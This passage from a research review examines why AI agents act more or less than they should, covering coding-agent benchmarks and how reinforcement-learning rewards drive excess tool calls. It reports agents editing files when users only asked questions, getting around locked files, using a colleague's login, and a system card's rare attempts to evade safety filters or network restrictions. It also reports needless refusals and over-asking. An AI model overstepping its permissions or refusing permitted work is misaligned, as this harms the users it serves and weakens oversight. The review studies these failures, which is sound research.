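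Overeager-Bench has no matching cases in which the larger action would have been right. An agent that did nothing would never overstep, so the rate of overstepping is meaningful only alongside the share of tasks completed. The automatic scoring was also somewhat harsh. When a person rechecked 50 runs, only 76% of the flagged ones were actual oversteps, and all the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

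### Edits that the task did not need

An agent can stay within its permissions and still change more code than the task requires. Developers often infer this from the size of an agent's changes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, November 2026) tested that inference on 7,660 successful solutions by 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The researchers split each solution into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the tests that decide whether the task is solved. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

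On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as human developers did on the same problems. Most of the excess was new tests and documentation. In program code alone, the typical model changed slightly fewer lines than the developers. On average, 11.3% of the code blocks in an agent's solution were unneeded, compared with 13.6% in a developer's. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages, the figures were 20.3% for agents and 21.5% for developers.

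Agents therefore look no worse than people on this measure, but the result depends on how strict the check is. A program can pass its tests without a block it needs, because tests miss some of what the program should do. A stricter check also compared the program's behaviour with and without each block, using the developer's solution as the reference, which favours developers. Under that check, agents went from 2.3 points ahead of developers on SWE-bench Verified to 4.5 points behind. On the original check, the only models that left clearly more unneeded code than developers were three versions of Gemini Flash.

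The unneeded code changed what the program did in 89% of the blocks that the researchers could test, for example by hiding an error that would otherwise have appeared. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while writing the fix itself, and almost none of it was left over from debugging, so deleting temporary files at the end would remove little.

The extra tests are harder to call excessive. The researchers planted small bugs in the finished code, and the agents' own tests caught 68% of them, compared with 77% for the tests used in grading. The extra tests may well be worth the time a reviewer spends reading them.

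Some of the unneeded code may not have been excess action either, because the agents never saw the grading tests and often could not have known which code was unneeded. Goel and colleagues tried to remove the unneeded code using only tests available to the agent. They found 67% of it, but more than half of what they removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed solutions no longer worked.

The study also covers only tasks that required some change to the code, so it can measure how far an agent goes beyond a necessary edit, but not whether it edits code when no change is needed.

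### Actions nobody asked for in realistic sessions

In another study from November 2026, Lim and Neo tested for edits that nobody had requested. They took the opening of a real coding session from a public collection and had a second model continue it, writing the user's messages and the tool output. This makes it harder for the tested model to recognise a test. When a judge compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, the sessions they came from 43% of the time, and test sessions written entirely by a model 29% of the time.

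In one scenario, the user asked only questions, such as why a program was slow. Three models from 2026 still edited files, Kimi K3 in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek made the change and then reported that it was feasible.

Those counts include edits to comments and documents. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the judge on three, each time because the edit had not affected the program. If the ten sessions are weighted to match the full set, the person would agree with only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. The rates for changes to working code could therefore be little more than half as high. The test also had no matching sessions in which the user wanted an edit, so a model that never edited a file would have scored best.

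In another scenario, the user asked for a feature that required editing a file that was locked. The models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When a project rule prohibited editing locked files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the lock, which suggests that they had treated it as a fault to repair. Kimi K3 still got around it in 13 sessions.

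Severe cases were rare. Scores ranged from 1 to 10 and reflected how far the model exceeded its instructions and how much harm could follow. The three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about 70% of sessions received the lowest score. Models used a colleague's login in between 1% and 6% of sessions, but this rate may be too low because some models never came across the login.

Developers can also monitor real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, during use inside the company, the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5. In each case the model was trying to finish the user's task.

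This rate can't be compared with the rates from the tests. A completion is a single model output, and one task can require many. If a task took 100 completions, a rate just under 0.01% could mean an attempt in almost 1% of tasks. The tests also create temptations on purpose, while most ordinary work has none. The rate also covers only attempts to evade restrictions, not unneeded edits or other unneeded actions that the user had permitted.

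### Whether models hold back when errors are costly

An agent should need more evidence before acting when a mistake would do more harm. The models tested in AgentAbstain showed little sign of following this rule. In cases that called for restraint, they were right 58.5% of the time when the task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8% of the time when it involved only writing a report.

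Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested the same point with exact costs in January 2026. They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and no answer earned nothing. A model that is right with probability c can expect c − λ(1 − c) points from answering, so it should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The model should answer if it is at least 50% sure with a penalty of 1 point, 91% sure with a penalty of 10, and 99% sure with a penalty of 100.

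The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% when the penalty was 10 or more. With that confidence, it should have left nearly every question blank, but its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time. Explicitly telling it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

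The researchers then applied the rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from −0.52 to −0.17 but stayed negative because the model was badly overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 89% and typically differed from its accuracy by 50 percentage points.

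These results complicate the comparison with overconfident investors, who should trade less once their confidence is corrected. These models were overconfident, but they also answered when they reported low confidence, so better calibration would have changed little unless something made them act on it. A model's stated confidence also may not be the estimate that drives its decision, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

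The test is limited evidence about agents. The models answered exam questions without tools, and the penalty was only a sentence in the prompt. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and the newest, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025. Newer models may have the same gap, since Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

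### Agents that ask, refuse or persist too much

Some tests find the opposite error. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ASK, RELAX, OR ACT?*, gave models problems with missing information that didn't always matter. For example, a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it. If the unknown preference would change the choice, the model should ask about it. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commute limits, the model should propose the smallest change to those limits that the rules permit.

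Half of the 4,320 problems called for a choice, and the other half called for a question or a change to the limits. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made 321 errors, 303 of them on problems where it should have made a choice. It failed on 14% of those problems and less than 1% of the others. Claude 5 Sonnet had the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on problems where a choice was already justified.

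GPT-6 Astra's hesitation depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the answer. In a separate set of 540 pairs, it got both problems right 76.7% of the time with the original instructions and 98.3% of the time when the instructions spelled out what each type of answer had to contain. Li and colleagues also gave the model a list of four responses, three of which involved asking or changing something, but in AgentAbstain the model received only a task and a set of tools and had to think of stopping by itself. This difference may explain why Li and colleagues found too many questions and AgentAbstain found too few.

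AgentAbstain also found needless caution. Opus 4.7 held back in 19% of the cases where it should have acted. In one case, it asked for a customer's account number although it needed only the order number, which the user had already given. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Campbell and colleagues in which language models refused 43.8% of legitimate cybersecurity tasks.

Research agents can also change course too rarely. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a web search returns nothing useful. They should write a new query, but they often open one of the irrelevant pages instead. To find out why, the researchers showed models the same search results either as the output of the model's own query or as outside information. Models stuck with the bad results significantly more often when the query was their own, an effect the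 researchers call *inertia bias*.

This is partly excess action, because opening a useless page wastes time and money. But an agent that overreacts to feedback would drop a reasonable query after one poor set of results, whereas these agents stuck with a query that had clearly failed. The two faults need opposite corrections, so a developer who sees a research agent visiting too many pages should check whether it is changing its plan too often or not often enough.

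### Which tests contain noise

Most of the tests outside trading give feedback with little or no randomness, so they cannot show whether an agent mistakes noise for information, as overconfident investors do.

| Test | Models tested | Does it include cases where acting is right? | Chance in the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 17 models, from GPT-4o to those of May 2026 | Yes, in matched pairs | None: tools return fixed results |
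| Qu and colleagues | Six models, including Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-4.6 | Yes, but not matched | None by design |
| Goel and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra | Yes, every task needs an edit | None by design |
| Lim and Neo | Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not in the questions-only scenario | Tool output varies, but carries no noisy score |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten models, mostly from 2025 | Yes, when confidence is high enough | No feedback after an answer |
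| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra and three others | Yes, in matched pairs | None: exact rules decide what is right |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test built with 2025 models | Yes, but not matched | Real search results, fixed for each case |

The search results are the closest to noisy feedback, since a small change in a query can return very different pages. But each case presents one fixed set of results, and the model has to recognise that they are irrelevant, not judge how much weight to give a chance result. Failures in the other tests show that a model is too ready to act, or too hesitant, when the facts are available, but not that it would respond wrongly to a lucky or unlucky result.

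A test of that response could use the same paired design and change only the amount of noise. Suppose a coding agent has rewritten a working function and a speed test shows a 3% improvement. The true effects of such rewrites average zero with a standard deviation of 2%, and the change is worth keeping only if it improves speed by more than 1%. In the first case, repeated timings of the unchanged program have a standard deviation of 0.5%. The agent should give the measured improvement a weight of 4/(4 + 0.25) = 0.94, which makes the expected improvement 2.8%, so it should keep the change. In the second case, the timings have a standard deviation of 4%. The weight falls to 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and the expected improvement to 0.6%, so the agent should restore the original.

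An agent that takes the reading at face value keeps both changes and fails the pair. An agent that has learned only to change less also fails, because it restores the original both times. To pass, the agent must use the spread of the timings. A tester could also withhold the timings and let the agent run the unchanged program itself, which would show whether it thinks to measure the noise before acting on the result.

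## How training can teach an agent to act too much

Noise teaches an agent to trade too much only if something treats lucky and unlucky results differently. Otherwise, training reinforces a purchase when the price happens to rise, but it also discourages trades that lose money by chance, and on average the two effects cancel.

### Why noise alone favours neither trading nor holding

GRPO belongs to a family called *policy-gradient* methods, which make an action more or less likely in proportion to the reward it earned. Suppose an agent trades with probability p and otherwise holds, and let z be the log-odds of trading, log(p/(1 − p)). In the simplest version, a trade with reward r changes z in proportion to (1 − p)r, and a hold with reward h changes it in proportion to −ph. Trades happen with probability p and holds with probability 1 − p, so

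average change in z ∝ p(1 − p) × (average r − average h)

Adding luck to every reward doesn't change the average update if the luck averages zero for both actions, because each action's average reward stays the same. This proof applies to any number of actions, even if luck affects trades much more than holds.

Noise slows learning. Suppose a trade earns nothing on average before a 0.1% fee, and luck moves each result by about 2%. The average update discourages the trade, but it takes about 1,600 trades for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. A short training run could by chance teach the agent to trade, or just as easily to hold.

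In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GRPO with a grader that makes mistakes. In their model, the direction of learning depends on J, the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. A grader that passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has a J of 0.5, so training still moves towards good answers, but more slowly. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, its accuracy rose if J was above zero and fell if J was below zero.

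*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports a less optimistic result. A model trained on corrupted rewards still improves, but it settles at a lower accuracy than one trained on clean rewards. The results probably differ because this paper's analysis includes a pull towards the original model, which matters more when the reward signal is weak. Noise does not favour action over inaction in either analysis.

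Several features of real training can upset this balance.

| Feature of training | What it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates | Acting, if most options are actions | Proved; effect on language-model agents inferred |
| Dividing rewards by the group's spread | Trades that usually win, even if they lose money overall | Overconfident forecasts measured; effect on trading inferred |
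| Rewarding success without charging for actions | Any action that helps at all | Incentive proved; mixed measurements in language models |
| Using only tasks that need an action | Always acting | Incentive proved; effect on agents inferred |
| Keeping the versions or memories with the best results | Whatever has the most variable results | Proved under simple assumptions; effect on agents inferred |

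### Choosing the highest noisy estimate

*Q-learning*, a reinforcement-learning method, estimates the value of each action in each situation. It updates each estimate using the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value among the actions available next. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually highest partly because of random error, so it is too high on average even if each estimate is unbiased. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this problem, now called *maximisation bias*, in 1993.

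Suppose an agent has ten options, one of which is to wait, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. All ten are worth zero, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, so the agent expects a gain that doesn't exist. It will also wait only a tenth of the time, because each option is equally likely to have the highest estimate. This does no harm while the options are equally good, but if acting is even slightly worse than waiting, about nine-tenths of the agent's decisions become excess actions.

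The agent acts even more often if the value of waiting is fixed at zero and it estimates only the other nine options. It then waits only if all nine estimates are below zero, which happens once in 512 decisions. If each action reduces the reward by half a standard deviation of the noise, the agent still waits only 4% of the time, rising to 81% if the reduction is two standard deviations.

In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the best action and the other to value it. Luck that makes an action look best in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the value is no longer inflated. But in the example with ten equal options, an agent that acts on the highest estimate in either set will still wait only a tenth of the time.

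An agent that learns from estimates can also trade too little. If a few unlucky trades make trading look worse than waiting, the agent stops trading and never collects the results that would correct its estimate. After a few lucky trades, it keeps trading, so it collects further results that correct its overestimate.

GRPO doesn't choose the highest estimate in this way, so maximisation bias affects a language model only when another step does, such as when an agent drafts ten plans and carries out the one with the highest score. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training. Some methods learn from attempts by an older version of the model and weight each attempt by exp(r/η), where r is its reward and η controls how strongly high rewards count. With only a few attempts, the model can quickly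 concentrate on those with the highest observed rewards.

This weighting also stops good and bad luck from cancelling out, because a gain raises the weight by more than an equal loss lowers it. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, a trade's average weight is exp(s²/2η²) times that of a hold with the same expected reward. When s equals η, the ratio is about 1.65, and a trade could lose up to half of s on average and still get at least as much weight as a hold. This follows from the formula, but Sakhi and colleagues studied reasoning tasks, not trading, and they recommend a milder rule.

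### What GRPO does with noisy scores

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the subtraction leaves the average update in the right direction and only multiplies its size by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of attempts in the group. The division can change the direction, because luck affects the standard deviation as well as the rewards.

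Suppose a developer trains an agent on historical prices, so that every attempt in a group faces the same market outcome. A fraction f of the attempts make the same trade and the rest hold. If the trade earns x, the group's average is fx and its standard deviation is |x|√(f(1 − f)). The score for trading is then

(x − fx) / (|x|√(f(1 − f))) = ±√((1 − f)/f)

with a plus sign for a gain and a minus sign for a loss. The size of the gain or loss has disappeared. If the trade gains $1 in 70% of cases and loses $3 in the other 30%, it loses 20 cents on average, but GRPO reinforces it because it wins more often than it loses. GRPO would also discourage a trade that gains $3 in 30% of cases and loses $1 in the rest, although it earns 20 cents on average. The division can therefore cause too much trading or too little, depending on whether an agent's typical trade has frequent small gains or rare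 large ones.

The same thing happens in any group of two attempts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Larger groups help if each attempt has its own luck, because the group's standard deviation then becomes nearly constant. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that GRPO's error from using a limited group is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size. But when all attempts share the same luck, as in a replay of past prices, the formula above holds for a group of any size.

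Bereket and Leskovec measured the effect on forecasts by training models to state the probability of a chance event and rewarding them according to how likely the forecast had made the actual outcome. Honest probabilities get the highest average reward. In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, GRPO pushed every forecast to 99% if the true chance was above one half and to 1% if it was below. The forecasts were off by an average of 24 percentage points with the division and 0.2 points without it.

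They repeated the test with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which predicted whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The average error was 29 points with the division and about 4 without it. The model predicted the more likely outcome about equally accurately either way, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

An agent that acted on such forecasts would trade too much. If a trade costs $5 and gains or loses $100, a 52% chance of success gives an expected gain of $4 before the cost, so the agent should hold. A forecast of 99% would raise the expected gain to $98, and the agent would trade. A forecast of 1% would be just as harmful if the agent could bet on a fall, but an agent that could only buy would miss good opportunities instead. These forecasts are the closest evidence that training can produce something like an investor's overconfidence.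 That agents would act on them is still an inference, and a weak one for some models, since Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that models' decisions to answer barely followed their stated confidence.

The division also magnifies noise when attempts are almost equally good. If eight attempts differ only by chance errors of 0.01, dividing by their spread makes those errors look as large as real differences of 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy, but made little difference in maths, where answers were either right or wrong. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the same effect for tasks on which rewards vary little. Rewards often vary little when an agent chooses between two nearly equivalent actions.

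Small groups can also give an attempt a score with the wrong sign, because one unusually high reward raises the average above the rewards of other good attempts. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) compared small groups with sets of 128 attempts and found these reversals most often in groups of two and four. In one setting, a model trained with groups of two reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for groups of eight. Using the median instead of the average raised accuracy for groups of two to 83.5%. These errors make learning less reliable, but they don't favour action in general.

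### Actions that cost nothing in the reward

A reward can encourage excess action without any noise if it leaves out the action cost. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give the condition for a model that earns R for a right answer and pays λ for each unit of cost. A tool call is worthwhile if

increase in the chance of a right answer > (λ/R) × extra cost of the call

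Many training programs reward only the final answer, so λ is zero. Training then rewards any call that helps at all, even one that raises the model's accuracy from 90% to 90.01%. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) notes that common methods control the number of calls only with a fixed limit, so calls below that limit carry no penalty.

Zeng and colleagues tracked how models used a Python interpreter while learning to solve maths problems with a variant of GRPO. A model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per problem. They then trained it further, deducting 0.05 per call from the reward for a right answer. On three test sets, this version used 1.7 rounds of calls per problem, compared with 5.1 under the original reward, and its average accuracy was about 1 point lower, so most of the extra calls contributed little. Because the two versions differed in the reward,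 this is good evidence that the lack of a deduction for calls caused much of the excess.

However, some of the added calls were useful. On one set of competition problems, training with free calls raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10% to 40%. After the same kind of training, a 32-billion-parameter model made fewer calls on easy arithmetic problems (0.5 rounds, down from 1.0) and more on hard ones.

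*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes how a reward for right answers can even discourage useful tool calls. GRPO often gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a call that worked can be penalized because the attempt later failed. Models tend to try again after a failed call, so wrong attempts often contain more tool use than right ones. If wrong attempts contain more tool-call text per turn, the total credit for calls is negative, even if most attempts succeed. In one training run, the model kept calling its tool about as often as before, but fewer calls ran successfully, and its accuracy fell below that of a model trained without tools.

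Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) also found that ordinary training produced little excessive action. After training on factual questions that benefited from a web search and maths problems that didn't, their model searched on less than 4% of the maths problems. They then repeated the training with a label resembling a web-index reference added to every factual question. When they added the same label to simple maths problems, the model searched on 40% of them, compared with 1% without the label.

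During training, the label reliably indicated that a search would help, so the model hadn't mistaken noise for information. It had learned a rule that didn't hold outside training. The reward did little to correct that rule, because the model could ignore the search results and still answer correctly. The habit formed only with the search tool, which the model had learned to use well. The same method produced little needless use of Python, on a task where the model barely improved.

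Some training setups directly reward an agent for acting. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image-cropping tool, and the models called the tool substantially more often. With this bonus, a model that is right 90% of the time without the tool would get the same average reward by using it and being right only 82% of the time. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for tool use raised the share of attempts that included a tool call from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy rose only modestly.

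### Tasks that always need an answer

Grading can also fail to reward restraint. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that language models make things up partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the same as setting the penalty to zero in the rule that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested, so a model with any chance of being right gets a higher expected score by guessing.

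An agent also has an incentive to act too much if it gets no credit for leaving things alone. If every coding task in training needs an edit, an agent that always edits scores as well as one that edits only when necessary. Adding a few tasks that need no edit may not be enough. Suppose they make up 5% of the set. An agent that always edits fails those and loses 5% of the available reward. An agent that recognises them all but wrongly holds back on 6% of the tasks that do need an edit loses 5.7%, so training would favour the agent that always edits.

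Training also can't reinforce restraint that the model never shows. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses approaches it already tries. If the model edits the file in every attempt, training has no example in which leaving it alone scores better. These incentives follow from simple arithmetic, but the extent to which they contribute to excess action in current agents is inferred.

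### Keeping the winners

Developers also choose among noisy results when they decide which version of an agent to keep. This can select lucky agents, as an earlier example showed, and it can also select active agents if their results vary more.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a trading agent that trade heavily and ten that mostly stay in cash. The active versions lose 2% on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, while the cautious ones break even on average, with a standard deviation of 1%. If all the results are independent, the best active version gains about 13% on average and the best cautious one about 1.5%. A developer who keeps the top performer will choose an active version about 99% of the time, even though the cautious ones do better on average.

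Real trading systems make similar choices automatically. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that gives more influence to agents with better past performance and another that chooses agents by their results on test data. It warns that repeated ranking can favour the same agents and that systems that learn from memory can fit past markets too closely. It doesn't show that these problems make the systems trade more.

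Memory can create the same bias within a single agent. If an agent saves only its successful trades as examples, it may never save a sensible decision to hold, because holding produces no profit to record. The agent then has no examples of when to wait.

### An offset towards calling tools

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the source of excess tool calls. They tested six small models on 1,295 requests that called for a tool and 1,062 that lacked necessary information, which the model should have asked for. In one incomplete request, a user wanted to play music on Spotify but hadn't named the song or the device. The models were right on 92 to 99% of the requests that needed a call, but on only 2 to 42% of the incomplete ones. Always calling a tool would have scored 55% overall, and the weakest model, Gemma-3-1B, scored 55.2%.

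To find out why, they trained a *sparse autoencoder* for each model, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, few of which are active at once. Some features were more active before the model called a tool, and others before it asked for information. Five or fewer of these features usually predicted the decision almost as well as the full internal activity did.

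They then calculated a margin m, the average activity of the call features minus that of the no-call features, and fitted

probability of calling = σ(βm + β₀)

where σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. If only the balance of features mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would call half of the time when m = 0. In all six models, β₀ was positive, and the probability at that point was between 84% and more than 99%. The models became neutral only when the no-call features were more active than the call features.

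To test whether this offset affected behaviour, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity by an amount calculated to cancel it.

| Model | Right when a call was needed | Right when it wasn't | Probability of calling at m = 0 | Change when a call was needed | Change when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% | 37.8% | 89% | −4.2 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 37.6% | over 99% | −4.7 | +17.0 |
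| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6% | 2.3% | 99% | −8.8 | +7.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% | 5.6% | 86% | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7% | 34.7% | 93% | −5.0 | +11.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0% | 41.7% | 84% | −2.1 | +4.1 |

Five of the six models became better at holding back, and overall accuracy rose in four, by between 0.8 and 5.1 points. It fell by 1.6 points in Gemma-3-1B. On a second test of 100 requests, which the researchers could run on four of the models, the same shifts raised average accuracy from 58.5% to 71.5% when the model should have held back and lowered it from 97.5% to 96% when it should have called.

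This is strong evidence that the features influence the decision to call, but weaker evidence for a fixed offset, because m = 0 is not a natural neutral point. The two groups contain different features, and equal average activity need not mean equal evidence. The estimate also depends on the method: with only five features on each side, Gemma-3-4B's probability of calling at m = 0 was 25% instead of 86%. Still, the offset favoured calling in 34 of 36 variations in how the researchers built the autoencoder. Boosting the no-call features by a fixed 50%, without calculating an offset, worked about as well in some models.

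Letting Qwen3.5-4B reason before it answered raised its accuracy on requests that needed no call from 36% to 59%, with little change on other requests. The estimated preference for calling at m = 0 remained, so reasoning seems to have helped the model detect missing information without removing its general tendency to call.

The tendency also seems to start before reinforcement learning, at least in Qwen3.5-4B. Shi and colleagues compared the finished model with the version released before *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and often use reinforcement learning. The probability of calling a tool at m = 0 fell from 96% before post-training to 89% after it, and the share of all test requests on which the model called tools fell from 66% to 59%. Post-training therefore reduced the tendency in this model rather than creating it.

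This comparison covers only one of the six models, and it doesn't show which part of the earlier training produced the tendency. The prompt could also contribute, since it gave the model a list of tools. The requests contained no noisy rewards, so the results don't show that the models had learned from lucky outcomes.

Reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency a model already has. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO, when several approaches are equally correct, training eventually favours the one that was most common at the start. If a model can answer a question correctly with or without a tool, and the reward doesn't penalise tool calls, it could learn to call the tool every time just because it did so more often than not at the start.

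## Training an agent to hold back

If a reward leaves out the downsides of acting, the first correction is to add a penalty for each action, and the second is to add cases where waiting is right, so that training can reinforce restraint. Reducing the noise comes third, because if the reward is still wrong, the agent will only learn the wrong behaviour sooner. All three corrections can make an agent too passive, so the developer should then check that it still acts when it should.

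### What an action should cost

If a tool call raises an agent's chance of success from 80% to 82%, and a success is worth 1, the call adds 0.02 on average and is worth making only if it costs less than that. The deduction for each call should equal its real cost on the same scale. If a finished task is worth $5 and a search costs 1 cent, the deduction should be 0.002, and a search that adds 0.02 is worth ten times its cost. The 0.05 per call that Zeng and colleagues deducted would suit a call that costs 25 cents.

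Training may miss a benefit as small as 2 points, because single successes and failures vary so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000 attempts per option

A GRPO group holds a few dozen attempts at most. If half of a group of 32 make the call, those attempts will succeed more often than the others in about 47% of groups, less often in about 36%, and equally often in the rest. A long training run combines many groups, but the model also has to learn which questions benefit from a call. In *$R^2$*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) used about 26,000 attempts in total to train a model that can crop images. That is enough to measure a 2-point benefit across all questions, but not separately for each of many kinds of question.

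The penalty for making a call has no noise, since it applies to every attempt that makes one. During training, the agent therefore learns about the penalty much faster than about the benefit of calling. In the experiments in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), the number of calls fell quickly under every method, and accuracy sometimes fell too.

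GRPO can also exaggerate a small charge. *APR* (2026), which studies penalties for long answers, points out that the size of the penalty stops mattering when all attempts in a group are equally correct. Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed, and four of them made a call at a charge of c. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those four a score of −1 and the others +1, whatever the value of c. The same division erased the size of gains and losses in the earlier trading example.

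In the example above, all eight attempts succeed in about 19% of groups. Training on those groups discourages the call more than seven times as strongly as training on the other groups encourages it, even if the penalty is only 0.001, a twentieth of the break-even level. A developer who calculates the correct penalty could therefore still train the agent to stop making a worthwhile call.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by dividing differences in the number of calls by the fixed maximum allowed, so a small penalty stays small. They also compare call counts only among correct attempts, as *Act Wisely* (2026) does, so that a model can't gain by failing with fewer calls.

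### Experiments that charge for tool calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, multiplied the reward for a right answer by a factor that falls with each tool call. They first tried adding a separate bonus for making fewer calls, but the model got the bonus without answering correctly.

In the version for PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, the reward for a right answer is 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one and 0.71 with two. A second search therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 22%, for example from 45% to over 55%. On one set of factual questions, the trained models settled at about one search per question.

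The GRPO version compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt at the same question, and it keeps that minimum throughout training. One lucky guess without a search can so set the target to zero. After that, a model that is right 80% of the time without searching gains from a search only if the search raises its accuracy above 92%.

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a budget of calls for each question before training. A second model estimates the budget by cutting a successful attempt down to its essential steps. Near the budget, one more call lowers the reward by about 0.17 of the reward for a success if the budget is three calls, and by 0.05 if it is ten. A label in the prompt raises or lowers this penalty, so the user can make the same model more economical or more thorough. These penalties limit overuse, but they don't represent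 what a search actually costs.

Two other methods penalize tool calls mainly where they are unlikely to help. *Learning When Not to Act* describes a penalty that shrinks as more of the attempts at a question fail. Zhao and colleagues penalize every call on questions that a model reliably answers without tools. On other questions, they penalize only the calls whose results seem to make no difference. To find these, they replace the returned image with random crops of the same picture and check whether the model's next step of reasoning becomes less likely.

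| Study and model | Test | Accuracy without charge | Accuracy with charge | Calls without charge | Calls with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Qian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B with PPO | Factual questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| Wang, Qian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B with PPO | Factual questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| *Learning When Not to Act*, Qwen2.5-7B | Five maths tests | 60.2% | 63.5% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
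| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | Seven image tests | 68.0% | 68.1% | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B, economical | GAIA, long research tasks | 40.2% | 39.8% | 8.26 | 3.42 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B, economical | GAIA, long research tasks | 51.3% | 57.4% | 10.66 | 5.20 |

The first four rows compare models trained by reinforcement learning with and without the charge. The last two compare the model trained with the charge to the same model before this training, so the higher accuracy at 27 billion parameters may come from the training rather than the charge. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO alone raised accuracy from 63.3% to 68.0%, and adding the charges cut calls by 12% while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. *Learning When Not to Act* also changed other parts of the training, so its gain in accuracy may have another cause.

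The number of tool calls can also rise or fall during training without an explicit penalty on calls. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports a fall from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12, while *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a rise from below one call to about one as accuracy improved.

On GAIA, 58.5% of the 9-billion-parameter model's reduction in calls came from attempts that had run to the 20-call limit before training, almost all of which had ended in wrong answers. Ye and colleagues used another model to classify the calls that training removed. It labelled 58% as repeats of an earlier call and 20% as adding no new information, but 21% as necessary.

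Small tests can make these methods look better or worse than they are. *AdaTIR* (2026) cites a 14.2% loss of accuracy under Wang, Qian and colleagues' method. This matches a fall from 23.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem out of 30. AdaTIR's method gained 6.6 points on the same test by solving two more problems, with 44.4% fewer calls.

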